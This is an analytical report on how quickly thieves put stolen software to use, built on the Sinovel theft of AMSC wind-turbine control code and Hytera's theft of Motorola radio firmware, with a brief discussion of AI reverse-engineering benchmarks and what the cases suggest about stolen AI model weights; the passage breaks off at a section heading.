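# Stolen source code that thieves put to use: how fast it worked, and what this suggests about stolen AI model weights

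## What is taken when code is stolen, and how to time its use

Source code theft is the copying of a company's or government's software without permission, usually by an employee, a business partner or a network intruder. It is a form of industrial espionage, which also includes the theft of drawings, recipes, chemical processes and prototypes. Unlike most of these, stolen software is already the product, so in principle it can run on the thief's machine the same day. A thief who takes a drawing of a jet engine still has to build the engine.

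Stolen code can take months or years to put to use, as two well-documented cases show. The Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel had altered code from its American supplier running within about three months, while the Chinese radio maker Hytera took about two years to launch a product with code from Motorola. The length of the delay and the reasons for it matter more now that some of the world's most valuable software consists of AI models, which are also files that a thief can copy.

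### From source code to model weights

Engineers write programs as text, called source code. For a program that controls a greenhouse fan, an engineer might write one line that sets a quantity named "maximum temperature" to 28 degrees, another that switches the fan on above that temperature, and a comment that tomatoes suffer when it is hotter. The chip in the fan controller cannot run this text, so another program, the compiler, translates it into an executable, a string of instructions for that kind of chip. The executable contains neither the name nor the comment, only instructions that amount to "fetch the number at this address, compare it with 28, and if it is larger, turn on this pin".

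*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recovering source code from executables, describes compiling as a one-way step. The compiler discards names and data structures, and it often rearranges the logic to make the program faster, for instance by dropping code that never runs. Many different source texts can produce the same executable, so no tool can work out for certain which one the engineer wrote. Decompilers, which work backwards from an executable, aim only for a text that behaves the same way and that a person can read.

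A thief who has only the executable can run the fan if he has the same chip. With patience, he can also find the 28 and change it to 30. Adding a humidity sensor is much harder, because he first has to work out how the whole program works. With the source code, he can add the sensor in an afternoon, compile the program for a different chip, and use the code as a base for the next version. But the source code may not record why the engineers chose 28, or which other rules they tried and dropped.

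Once the controller ships, the executable sits in the device's memory as firmware, the built-in software that makes the device work. Every customer therefore has a copy, though manufacturers often lock or encrypt the memory. Customers do not get the source code, so firmware thieves usually target that.

Model weights are a different kind of object. Suppose the engineer drops the 28-degree rule and instead trains a very small model on a season of a grower's own decisions about the fan. Training produces three numbers: 2, 1 and −120. The controller multiplies the temperature by 2, adds the humidity in percent multiplied by 1, subtracts 120, and runs the fan if the result is above zero. At 30 degrees and 70 percent humidity the result is 10 and the fan runs; at 22 degrees and 50 percent it is −26 and the fan stays off. The three numbers are the weights, and doing the sum is inference. A thief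 who copies the weights, along with the few lines of code that do the sum, has the whole controller. (A frontier model has vastly more weights, and running it takes specialised hardware and software.)

Nobody wrote those numbers, so the makers have no names or comments that the thief lacks. Even the makers of a large model cannot read its weights the way they would read a program. The weights are still fairly easy to change, because whoever holds them can train them further on new examples, which is also how the makers adjust their own models. But the thief cannot build the successor from the file alone, because that also takes the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power. For example, the thief cannot reconstruct the grower's season from 2, 1 and −120.

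### Executables are becoming easier to rebuild

AI models have begun to make it easier to change a program when only its executable is available, which had been hard for decades. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation group METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an entire program without its source code. The model can run the original and read its documentation, and the task counts as solved only if the replacement produces identical output on every test, including tests the model never saw. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours at a cost of $251, and its best versions failed one test out of 2,001. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs are open source, so the models may have been trained on them, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that memorization helped. The programs are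 also command-line tools, which print their results as text and so give an observer much more to copy from than firmware that drives a motor.

Zhang (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, dealt with the memory problem by testing models on programs that none of them could have seen. Experts wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging 16,900 lines, and turned them into 262 executables with protections against analysis. The test, SRE-Bench, measures whether a model can work out what an executable does. In August 2026 the strongest of five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved 31.5 percent of the executables. A month later OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the new model solved 88.0 percent of the benchmark's tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The two results are not directly comparable, because each executable carries several tasks and Zhang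 used the stricter measure of counting only executables that were fully solved. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks in one attempt, so the improvement between the two models was still very large.

Code recovery is less advanced for small devices. Kohli and colleagues found that the leading recovery methods did worse on a compact instruction set common in embedded chips, and even worse on programs in languages other than C. They also warn that a language model can produce clean-looking code that behaves slightly differently from the original, which is a serious problem in software that controls machinery. However, their controlled experiments used fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the results probably understate what the best systems can do.

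This affects how well old cases apply today. A thief who took only an executable in 1995 or 2015 could do little to change it, but a thief who takes one now and has access to a frontier model may be able to get a usable replacement for a mid-sized program in days.

### What the thief has to know already

To use stolen code, a thief needs what economists and management scholars call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Someone who has never built a radio will get little out of another firm's radio code, even if the code is complete.

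They could not measure absorption directly, so they tested the idea through research spending. If firms do research partly to understand other people's research, they should do more of it where outside knowledge is harder to learn. Across 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, research spending rose more with the relevance of basic science, which takes work to apply, than with the relevance of applied science, which is closer to ready for use. This supports the theory, but only indirectly. The firms were also learning by ordinary means, so extending the result to thieves is an inference.

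Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people or acquiring companies, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own products and routines. A thief who recruits the victim's engineers gets people who know the code but do not yet know the thief's machines. A program that is ready to run comes close to an extreme case the article allows for, in which a firm can take in outside knowledge without any specialised expertise and its own research therefore makes no difference.

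Stolen designs lie at the other end of the scale, according to Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology. Their paper *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) compares Germany's naval rivalry with Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to copy American stealth fighters. It concludes that weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it used to be, even with the help of espionage. Much of the know-how is tacit, learned through practice and never written down, and it is spread across many people. In an interview with Gady (2019), they added that stolen designs may be out of date or may omit how to make a material or fit the parts together, that the copier needs an advanced industrial base, and that an impurity in a turbine blade can cause a disaster. Mauro Gilli gave the example of China's jet engines, which he said still exploded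 in ground tests after work that began in the 1980s. Working software might be an exception, because its makers have already integrated and debugged it, and a computer will run it whether or not the thief understands it. But this holds only to the extent that the thief's equipment resembles the victim's, since code written for one maker's sensors and motors may be useless or dangerous when used with another's.

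### Three measures

The question "How fast did it work?" is therefore too loose, so this report uses three measures instead. Time to first run is the interval from the theft to the thief's first working run of the stolen software. Time to product is the interval from the theft to the sale or routine use of something that contains the software. Routine use covers intelligence services and ministries, which have nothing to sell. Independent upkeep is the thief's ability to repair, change and replace the software without its makers' help, so it has no single date.

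Thefts often go on for months, so it makes sense to measure the time to use from the day the thief first had enough code to run the program, although the evidence may only narrow that day down to a few months. The thief may then have delayed a product while waiting for a safety certificate, a customer or the right moment to retire an older model, so a long interval does not prove that the code was hard to use.

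If the thief fixes a fault that the makers never fixed, or moves the program to a new chip, that is good evidence of upkeep. The strongest evidence is a working clean-room redesign, in which engineers who have never seen the stolen code write a replacement for it. Going back to steal the next release is evidence against upkeep. Help from the victim's former engineers makes upkeep harder to judge, because they bring part of the makers' knowledge with them.

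An invented case shows how much the measures can differ. In March a rival greenhouse supplier bribes a technician for the fan controller's executable and buys the same chip from a catalogue. Its time to first run is one day and its time to product is three months, both about as short as a thief could hope for. The following spring the chip's manufacturer stops making it. The old executable will not run on the replacement, the rival has no source code, and nobody on its staff knows how the program reaches its decisions. It can bribe the technician again, start from nothing or, these days, see whether an AI model can help. A second thief who took the source code and studied it for fourteen months before selling anything would do far worse on both intervals, but would need only a few weeks to adapt the program to the new chip.

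### What court records show, and which thefts reach a court

Court files are among the best sources for such dates because lawyers can compel a company to hand over emails and download logs, witnesses testify under oath, and experts compare the two programs line by line. Sales records come out too, because damages depend on them, so time to product is usually the easiest of the three measures to establish. Time to first run depends on whether an engineer mentioned it in a message that survived. Upkeep is the hardest, because the court record ends with the case and the thief's later work on the code happens out of sight, often in another country. An indictment or complaint gives only one side's allegations, and if the parties settle, no court tests them. A victim seeking damages also gains from showing early and heavy use, while a defendant gains from showing the opposite.

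*§1839. Definitions* (2021), in the U.S. Code, defines a trade secret as business, technical or similar information, including programs and codes, that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Misappropriation covers knowingly acquiring a trade secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and disclosing or using it without consent. Reverse engineering does not count as improper.

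Acquisition alone can thus be enough, so a court may find that a company took a program without deciding whether the program ran. A verdict proves theft, but the evidence of use has to come from elsewhere in the case file.

A larger difficulty is that thefts are more likely to become known when the stolen code works. The thief leaves the original in place, so the victim sees nothing missing. Victims typically find out when a product containing the code goes on sale and someone recognises a familiar error message or takes the device apart. If the thief never gets the code to work, there is no product to examine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that thieves copy 100 programs and get 20 of them into products. If victims discover half of those 20 thefts but only one in twenty of the other 80, there are 14 known cases, and the code worked in 10 of them. An observer would put the success rate at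 71 percent when it was really 20. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as long as victims discover thefts mainly through sales, known cases will overstate the success rate. They can show how fast stolen code has come into use but are a poor guide to how often that happens.

The record can also understate how well stolen code works. A government that runs stolen software inside its own ministries puts nothing on the market, so its success may never come to light. And when security staff notice a large download and police arrest the employee at the airport, the case enters the record as a theft without any use, although the code might have run well the following week.

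## American Superconductor and Sinovel: wind-turbine control code

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company now called AMSC, supplied the electronics and software that controlled the wind turbines of Sinovel, then China's largest turbine maker. In March 2011 an AMSC engineer copied the company's source code on Sinovel's behalf, and 87 days later an altered version was on a turbine in the Gobi Desert. The evidence is unusually good because the engineer confessed, log files recorded the uploads, the FBI copied software from four Sinovel turbines, and an American jury convicted Sinovel. The case also helps compare having a working copy of software with having its source code, because Sinovel already had a working copy of earlier AMSC software in 2010 and still sought the source code.

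### What the code did

The grid needs alternating current at a steady frequency, but a turbine's blades turn faster or slower with the wind. A power converter, a cabinet of fast electronic switches between the generator and the grid, converts the generator's varying output to the steady frequency the grid needs. AMSC's converter module was the PM3000. A second computer, the programmable logic controller, runs the rest of the machine, including turning the turbine to face the wind and setting the angle of the blades. *China Corporate Espionage Boom Knocks Wind Out of U.S. Companies* (Riley and Vance, 2012) compares the controller's size to a couple of cigarette cartons. Josh Mayers, the FBI agent in charge of the case, said in an interview with Michigan State University's Center for Anti-Counterfeiting and Product Protection that the logic controller sat at the foot of the tower and the power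 module at the top, and that the two exchanged signals within milliseconds.

Sinovel wanted low-voltage ride-through, which keeps a turbine connected to the grid during a brief drop in voltage. When a tree falls on a power line, the voltage nearby can drop sharply for a fraction of a second. Power is voltage times current, and a converter burns out if it carries too much current. If the voltage falls to a third of normal, a turbine that was delivering 1.5 megawatts can deliver only about 0.5, while the wind drives the blades as hard as before. In half a second, the turbine takes in about 500 kilojoules that it cannot pass on. Disconnecting is the easy way to protect the electronics, but the grid then loses a generator when its voltage is already too low. If hundreds of turbines disconnect together, the disturbance can spread.

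A turbine with ride-through stays connected to the grid during a voltage dip. In ESIG's *China Experience in Securing the Power Grid with High Wind Penetration*, a Chinese grid engineer explained that China's later standard covers how deep and how long a dip the turbine must survive, how it restores its power afterwards and what current it supplies to support the voltage. Ride-through involves both the converter's program and the logic controller's, because the converter has to react within milliseconds while the controller holds the turbine back without shutting it down. Eric Lane, a patent lawyer who summarised the indictment for CleanTechies, wrote that both programs used AMSC's ride-through software and that, according to prosecutors, the engineer took source code for both.

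### Why Sinovel needed the upgrade

State Grid, which runs most of China's grid, began to require ride-through in 2009, and the national energy agency adopted the policy in 2011, according to *AMSC sues Sinovel over breach of contract and IP infringement* (Wang, 2011). The rule had little effect at first. *Wind Power Incidents in China*, an article in Power Magazine by academics from North China Electric Power University, reports that most turbines in service still lacked the feature and that arguments over cost delayed retrofits.

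Then, on 24 February 2011, a voltage dip disconnected 598 turbines from the grid at Jiuquan, in Gansu province. On 17 April another 702 disconnected at Jiuquan and 644 at Zhangjiakou, in Hebei, and wind output in each place fell by about half. The electricity regulator told the industry in a circular to upgrade as soon as possible but set no timetable, according to Eco-Business' *China reiterates necessity of LVRT capability for wind turbines*. An official said 34,000 turbines needed upgrading, at a cost of several tens of thousands of yuan each, and he expected within months a national standard that required ride-through. By August the regulator was inspecting wind farms across the country. Four incidents at Jiuquan had by then disconnected 2,978 turbines, China Daily (2011) reported.

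Sinovel installed 4.39 gigawatts of wind turbines in China in 2010, about 23 percent of the market, and all its existing 1.5-megawatt turbines ran on AMSC electronics. AMSC therefore assumed that Sinovel would have to get the upgrade from AMSC, whatever their other disagreements.

AMSC and Sinovel disagreed mostly about money. The price of a turbine had fallen by about 40 percent, while multiyear contracts kept Sinovel's payments to AMSC steady. According to Riley and Vance, AMSC's parts made up about 12 percent of the cost of a Sinovel turbine in 2008 and 18 percent in 2011. In March 2011 Sinovel owed AMSC more than $100 million and had contracted to buy over $700 million more, prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sinovel Corporation and Three Individuals Charged in Wisconsin* (2013). In its *Form 10-K* for the year to March 2011, AMSC restated its revenue because it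 could not be reasonably sure that some Chinese customers would pay, including Sinovel as of 30 September 2010.

The outages made the upgrade much more pressing while the theft was under way, but they cannot have prompted the theft. Sinovel was recruiting its insider months before the first large disconnection, and he downloaded the code only 11 days after it.

### The copy of 2010

In the late summer or early autumn of 2010, Mayers said, engineers from AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, Windtec, visited Sinovel turbines in the Gobi and found one running software that differed from the licensed version. They took screenshots back to their laboratory in Klagenfurt and concluded that someone had tampered with the software. AMSC suspected Sinovel but did not want to offend its biggest customer. It kept selling to Sinovel but added encryption and a time limit, so that the software would shut off if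 Sinovel stopped paying.

In July 2011 AMSC's investigators opened a turbine at a different site and found a nearly identical power converter from another firm, Dalian Guotong Electric, in place of AMSC's own. According to Riley and Vance, it was running an older version of AMSC's control software that Sinovel had obtained the year before and its engineers had decrypted. Sinovel owned 20 percent of Guotong, and Sinovel's president, Han Junliang, had helped to create Guotong in 2010 and was its chairman.

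These two accounts are not quite consistent. In Mayers's, AMSC added encryption only after it found the tampering, but in the other, Sinovel removed some encryption from the copy in the Guotong converter. Perhaps the software had weaker protection from the start, or perhaps Sinovel's engineers broke the new encryption before the end of the year. WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that AMSC looked for a culprit among its own staff because it was fairly sure nobody at Sinovel could have broken the encryption. There was a culprit on the staff, but the encryption may still have been weaker than AMSC believed.

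Either way, Sinovel could run AMSC's program on another company's hardware without AMSC's help, which was nearly enough to build more of the same turbine. The upgrade would have been harder, because decrypting a program yields only the executable. To add ride-through, Sinovel's staff would have had to find the instructions that control the turbine in the first milliseconds of a voltage dip and rewrite them without disrupting anything else, and a mistake could wreck a converter.

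The thieves could perhaps have waited for AMSC's upgrade and cracked that too. But the upgrade would have been designed for AMSC's hardware, and Sinovel seems to have wanted the freedom to use other hardware. AMSC (2011) alleged that the theft was meant to bring the turbines in the field up to the proposed grid codes and potentially to let Sinovel use core electrical components from other manufacturers. Components differ in their limits and response times, so the program has to change with them, and again whenever the grid rules do.

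These are ordinary engineering tasks for someone with the source code. In chats quoted in the indictment, the engineer told his contacts at Sinovel that he had sent them the "full code". He wrote that Sinovel could "separate from AMSC" if they managed to adapt it, according to PIMagazine Asia's *Sinovel Indicted for Stealing Trade Secrets*.

### The engineer

Even with the source code, an outsider can take a long time to learn how a control system works. Sinovel avoided most of that delay by recruiting Dejan Karabasevic, a Serbian engineer who headed the automation department in Klagenfurt. Mayers describes him as a rising star who loved climbing and servicing Sinovel's turbines in China and resented American Superconductor's plan to make him a manager in Austria.

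He began talking to Sinovel in the autumn of 2010, soon after AMSC found the altered software. In December he sent Sinovel his AMSC contract to review, and by January Sinovel was looking for an apartment for him in Beijing. It offered him $1.7 million over six years, about double his salary. CleanTechies noted that for part of that time he would appear to be working for a Chinese maker of turbine blades. PIMagazine Asia reported that Sinovel paid him only $20,000 and never gave him the job, though his arrest that summer would have disrupted the arrangement anyway.

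### From the download to a running turbine

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Company Sinovel Wind Group Convicted of Theft of Trade Secrets* (2018), which summarises the trial evidence, Karabasevic secretly downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt on 7 March 2011. Riley and Vance instead place AMSC's control-system code on a secure server in Klagenfurt with no internet connection. Both accounts could be right if the converter's code was in Wisconsin, where AMSC developed it, and the logic controller's code was in Austria, but that is a guess.

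Karabasevic gave notice at the end of March. He had about three months of leave to use up, during which AMSC let him keep his access to its systems, and he told colleagues that he would spend it travelling. He went to Beijing, to a two-storey apartment that Sinovel had provided along with a test bench, a set-up that reproduced the turbine's logic controller and power module. The known dates, counted from the download, are these:

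| Date in 2011 | Event | Days since download | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Karabasevic downloads the source code | 0 | Trial evidence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice |
| 31 March | Sinovel turns away a shipment from AMSC | 24 | Riley and Vance |
| 10 May | Karabasevic starts five days of steady work on the code | 64 | His confession, reported by Riley and Vance |
| 2 June | First logged upload of altered code to a turbine | 87 | Log files, reported by Riley and Vance |
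| 10 June | Second logged upload | 95 | The same log files |
| About 12 June | AMSC technicians copy the turbine's software | 97 | Riley and Vance |
| 15 June | AMSC's chief executive hears that the code is stolen | 100 | Riley and Vance |
| July | Stolen code in more than 1,000 turbines | 116 to 146 | AMSC's allegation in a Beijing court |

The time to first run was therefore at most about 87 days, and probably less. After his five days in the apartment, Karabasevic travelled to a wind farm with three Sinovel employees to test the code on working turbines, possibly before 2 June. The program may have run on the test bench even earlier. Prosecutors also alleged a successful "voltage sag" test, which checks how a turbine responds to a dip in voltage. One of the Sinovel employees told Karabasevic on Skype that the success was "all because of you", according to Lane's summary of the indictment.

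Engineering seems to have taken up little of the 87 days. In the first 64 days, before the work he described to the Austrian police, Karabasevic resigned and moved to China. The remaining 23 days ended with the first logged upload.

The whole job surely took longer than five days, though. He had held the code for two months by then and had known it for much longer, and AMSC had probably written most of what Sinovel wanted. AMSC had been testing a new version of its control software on the Gobi turbine, with a built-in command to stop the turbine when the test period ended. AMSC's technicians climbed the tower in June because the blades were still turning weeks after the test period ended. Someone had evidently disabled the shutdown. The technicians sent a copy of the software to Klagenfurt, where their colleagues concluded that Sinovel had complete access to the source code.

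Sinovel had already cut off its supplier by the time of the first logged upload. It refused a shipment worth about $70 million on 31 March, 63 days earlier. Sinovel may already have been confident that the code would work, or it may simply have been able to wait, since it had $1.7 billion of unsold inventory at the end of 2010 and hardly needed more parts.

Preparing the theft took longer than adapting the code. Mayers estimates that six or seven months passed between the first plans and the completed theft, and a thief without an insider would have had to spend time finding another way to get the code.

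Of the three people in Klagenfurt who could have taken the code, only Karabasevic was in China when the uploads took place, so AMSC soon identified him as the thief. The Austrian police arrested him when he came home around the end of June to see his daughter, and he pleaded guilty. Accounts of his sentence differ. Riley and Vance give one year in jail and two on probation, Power Magazine's *AMSC Former Employee Convicted in Sinovel Intellectual Property Case* gives three years in prison, and Mayers remembers nine months, during which Karabasevic went out to work by day. A three-year sentence with two years suspended would reconcile the two press reports.

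### Why it went so quickly

AMSC had written the stolen code for Sinovel's own turbines, so Sinovel did not have to adapt it to unfamiliar equipment. The 1.5-megawatt turbines already contained AMSC's converter and logic controller.

Turbines already in the field needed only new software, but new turbines also needed converters, which Sinovel had stopped buying from AMSC. Guotong supplied them instead. Its converter was similar enough to AMSC's to run the decrypted 2010 software, so the newer code probably needed little change to run on it too. The software would have needed far more work if Guotong had designed its converter from scratch.

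Sinovel also had people who understood the stolen code. Cohen and Levinthal's doubts about hired expertise hardly apply to Karabasevic, who had serviced these turbines. Prosecutors charged him along with two Sinovel employees, Su Liying, the deputy director of its research department, and Zhao Haichun, a technology manager. Sinovel's engineers had already got an earlier version of the software working, and they could try the new code on the test bench and then on a real wind farm without outside permission.

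Comparing Sinovel before and after the download gives some idea of how much the source code and Karabasevic added. In the autumn of 2010 Sinovel had the same turbines and staff, and at some point that year it had an executable copy of the software. There is no sign that it produced a ride-through upgrade in the months before the download. With the source code and Karabasevic, it had one in about three months. This is only one case, and Sinovel may have stopped trying on its own once it had found a recruit. It also got the code and the engineer together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

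### From one turbine to many

AMSC told a Beijing court that the stolen code was in more than 1,000 Sinovel turbines by July. If so, the time to product was four to five months. The number is large but not absurd, since Sinovel installed the equivalent of about 2,900 turbines of 1.5 megawatts each in 2010 alone.

The pace is harder to believe. If the rollout began after the second logged upload, Sinovel must have converted roughly 20 to 50 turbines a day. That would be difficult if technicians had to visit each tower, but much easier over a network, and Mayers said that Sinovel could replace the software on its Massachusetts turbines over the internet. However, operators of some Chinese wind farms later said that they could not finish their ride-through retrofits before 2014. Sinovel may have moved faster with its own machines, but the figure is still a claim by a company that was suing for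 damages.

The evidence from Massachusetts is much stronger. Sinovel put up four 1.5-megawatt turbines there, two in Fairhaven and one each in Charlestown and Scituate. The project received public stimulus money and a waiver for foreign turbines, partly on the grounds that the turbines would contain electronics from a local company, AMSC. By 2012 the FBI suspected that the turbines also contained software stolen from AMSC.

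Mayers and his colleagues had never searched a wind turbine. They practised climbing in harness, then went in at night with the cooperation of the owners, who told Sinovel only that a turbine would be offline for what sounded like routine maintenance. The team worried most that Sinovel would find out and reinstall the licensed software over the internet. At the top of each tower, they copied the software from the power module. Specialists then spent a couple of months comparing it with AMSC's licensed version, the code Karabasevic had taken, and his alterations, which investigators had recovered in part from the Beijing apartment.

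The comparison was convincing because the FBI found the version of AMSC's software that Karabasevic had changed. Sinovel was AMSC's customer, so finding AMSC's ordinary software in a Sinovel turbine would not have proved theft.

Sinovel commissioned these turbines in 2011 and 2012, according to Lane's summary of the indictment. The time to product for the copied software was therefore at most about 21 months, and less than ten if the turbines commissioned in 2011 had the altered code from the start. AMSC's much shorter interval is based on its figure for China.

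The Massachusetts turbines also provide a little evidence on whether Sinovel could manage without Karabasevic, who was under arrest or serving his sentence for much of the time between the theft and the completion of the last turbine. Sinovel's engineers lived nearby under a two-year service agreement and installed patches and upgrades, so they could evidently keep the machines running. It is unknown whether any of the patches changed the stolen code or whether Sinovel ever wrote a replacement for it, so the case leaves largely open whether Sinovel could maintain the code on its own.

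### Sinovel's defence and the verdict

Sinovel always denied the theft. In 2011 its brand manager, Xiao Qiang, told Wang that an in-house team had developed the ride-through technology. He said Sinovel had stopped accepting shipments because AMSC's products did not meet State Grid's requirements, and that AMSC had ignored years of requests to update the products. Sinovel filed countersuits in China for $207 million over defective equipment and other problems.

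Part of this may be true. Most Chinese turbines lacked ride-through in early 2011, and AMSC was still testing new software on a Sinovel turbine that spring. A customer might well refuse a shipment from a late supplier. But AMSC's slowness, if real, would also have been a motive for the theft. The claim of in-house development is also hard to reconcile with the presence of Karabasevic's altered code in the Massachusetts turbines.

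By the trial in January 2018, the defence had changed. Williams reports in *Trial involving Chinese wind energy firm Sinovel begins in US* that Sinovel's lawyer, Jeffrey Tsai, told the jury Karabasevic had downloaded the code alone and for himself. Sinovel also argued that there was no evidence he had taken the code without authorisation, and that AMSC had failed to protect it properly, WGBH reported. The last argument matters because information is legally a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. AMSC had restricted access and used passwords, but it had also let a departing engineer keep his access for months.

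On 24 January, after an 11-day trial in Madison, the jury convicted Sinovel of conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary, the trial evidence showed that Sinovel had recruited Karabasevic through Su and Zhao, that he downloaded the source code on 7 March 2011, and that Sinovel copied software compiled from it into the Massachusetts turbines. The verdict supports these points but does not establish AMSC's figure of 1,000 turbines. The May and June dates and the account of the Guotong converter come from press reports on the confession, the log files and AMSC's investigation. These reports are detailed and consistent with one another, but several rely on information from AMSC.

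Chinese courts were much less receptive. AMSC sought $1.2 billion there in four cases, and the Beijing police declined to open a criminal investigation. Early rulings concerned only which tribunal should hear the claims, and AMSC (2014) reported winning several of them. By the following summer, Sinovel was telling American judges of a "complete victory" in the Chinese courts, according to the Seventh Circuit's ruling in *Sinovel Wind Grp. Co., Ltd v. Crabb* (2015). The Chinese government owned 18 percent of Sinovel, according to the same ruling.

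The American judge sentenced Sinovel on 6 July 2018 (date inferred from the Taipei Times, 2018). He found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and imposed a fine of $1.5 million, the most the law allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. When prosecutors brought the charges, they had said the fine could be up to twice the alleged loss of over $800 million. Most of what Sinovel paid went to AMSC under a settlement, with $32.5 million paid that week and $25 million within the year. Sinovel also paid $850,000 to other victims. The settlement comes to about a tenth of the loss that the court found.

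### What Sinovel gained

AMSC nearly went under. Its quarterly revenue fell from $97.2 million to $9.1 million in a year. Its workforce shrank from 848 in March 2011 to 599 by the end of August, and more layoffs followed. Much of this damage came from Sinovel breaking its contracts, which it could hardly have done so easily without the code.

The code solved a technical problem for Sinovel and let it stop paying a supplier, but the company's larger problem was a shortage of buyers. China had more than 80 turbine makers in a market that analysts thought could support about ten. Sinovel had unsold inventory, and its customers owed it $2 billion. Riley and Vance thought the obvious solution was to sell abroad, but AMSC could sue in any country that imported turbines containing its code. Sinovel's first major international contract, with the Irish developer Mainstream Renewable Power, stalled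 in 2011 after AMSC made the theft public.

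## Motorola and Hytera: digital radio firmware

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, took the firmware of its main competitor, Motorola, in about 2008 and began to sell radios based on it in 2010. Unlike Sinovel, which already had turbines with the right electronics, Hytera had no finished digital radio that could run the stolen code. The case therefore suggests how long it takes to put stolen code to use when the thief still has to build the machine. Hytera also made a documented attempt to remove the stolen code, which it began in 2020 after losing a jury trial in Chicago.

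Hamilton (2024) notes in the appeals-court opinion *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* that Hytera concedes the theft and contests only the damages. The other open question is whether Hytera's newer radios still depend on Motorola's work.

### What the firmware does

An analogue two-way radio sends the speaker's voice as a continuously varying signal. A digital mobile radio, or DMR, first turns the voice into numbers, and software does most of the processing. DMR is a published standard, so radios of different makes can work together. It fits two conversations onto one channel by giving them alternate time slots of 30 milliseconds.

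Suppose a firefighter presses the talk button. The application layer, the part of the firmware closest to the user, registers the press and looks up which group to call. The protocol stack, which sets the sequence of steps two radios follow to communicate, announces the call. Signal-processing code suppresses the noise of the fire and compresses the speech. A timer and a scheduler then hand each piece of speech to the transmitter at the right moment, because a piece sent a few milliseconds late can collide with the other conversation on the channel. In his colleagues' radios, one routine detects the incoming signal. Another, the squelch, turns on the loudspeaker, which it otherwise keeps off to block static.

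Middleware sits beneath all this, providing services that the other parts share and passing messages between them. Below it, a hardware abstraction layer translates general commands such as "transmit now" into instructions for a particular chip. If the layers are well separated, engineers can move the firmware to a new chip mainly by rewriting the lowest layer. Motorola had built its firmware from separate modules arranged in layers, and at the trial it claimed this architecture as a trade secret, along with the code.

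### Three years without a prototype

Hytera was in a hurry to develop digital radios. American regulators had announced rules in 2004 that pushed users to switch from analogue, and a 2007 Hytera presentation called DMR critical and named Motorola as the competitor to leapfrog. But about two weeks after the engineer G.S. Kok arrived from Motorola in February 2008, he wrote to Hytera's chief executive, Chen Qingzhou, that he was surprised "we do not have a prototype after three years". The trial judge, Charles Norgle, quoted the email in findings he issued in January 2021, which Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* to the Supreme Court reprints.

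Hytera told the court that by then it had a prototype that was about 75 percent complete. Sundeep Rangan, an engineering expert who testified for Motorola, concluded from the same records that the work was at a much earlier stage, with a test rig that used a PC in place of a keypad and screen. The rig could echo back part of a sound but could not carry a two-way exchange. Rangan also found no operating system, no way to make an emergency call, and no proof that the device could communicate with another maker's radio.

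Some of this disagreement is about what to call a prototype. *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025), a later ruling in the same case by Judge Martha Pacold of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, says both that Hytera had no working prototype and that a Hytera employee, Professor Sun Pengfei, developed an "original DMR prototype" in 2007. Hytera never turned Sun's work into a product.

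Hytera's internal messages also support Motorola's version, and they are stronger evidence than a paid expert's opinion. One engineer reported many problems with the protocol stack in January 2007 and was still reporting them in June 2008. Another former Motorola engineer, Y.T. Kok, described Hytera's software in July 2008 as a "monolithic, spaghetti system". In such a program every part can affect every other part, so fixing one part tends to break another, and engineers cannot reuse a single part in another radio.

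Still, three years of failure had given Hytera some of the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal describe. Its engineers made radios and had worked on this standard, so they could say exactly what they were unable to do. They were soon sending questions about those problems to someone inside Motorola.

### The theft and the first sales

Chen first approached G.S. Kok, who worked for Motorola in Malaysia, in June 2007. According to Hamilton, Chen presented the move as a chance to set up a research centre there and offered him 600,000 Hytera shares, worth about $2.5 million once the company went public. After he joined, Kok helped recruit two colleagues, Y.T. Kok and Sam Chia. Hytera puts the number of further recruits at six, all from the same Malaysian research site.

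Y.T. Kok stayed at Motorola for a time while secretly on Hytera's payroll. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred documents to answer specific requests from Hytera about problems with its own radios. He and Chia eventually took more than 10,000 documents from two secure databases, including the firmware's source code. The documents explained what each part of the code had to do and how Motorola tested it.

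Hytera's engineers could benefit from the specifications as soon as they read them. By July 2008 Y.T. Kok was presenting a "common platform architecture" to his new colleagues, which was Motorola's modular design under another name. He also wrote the specification for its operating-system layer, copying much of it from a confidential Motorola document.

Hytera began selling radios with the stolen code in 2010 and extended the line until 2014. It therefore took about two years to bring a product to market, or between 18 and 30 months counting from the downloads of June 2008. The estimate is rough because the courts give only the year of the first sale and do not say on which day the source code left Motorola.

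Neither Norgle's findings nor Pacold's ruling gives a date for the first Hytera radio that ran Motorola's code. In September 2009 Sun wrote in an email that the common platform architecture was very important for standardising Hytera's future products, so Hytera had committed itself to Motorola's design by then, though it may not have had a working radio. An engineer could also have compiled one of the stolen libraries, such as the noise suppressor, and run it on a PC within days of receiving it. The record supports only an upper limit of about two years on the time to first run.

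### Why Hytera needed longer than Sinovel

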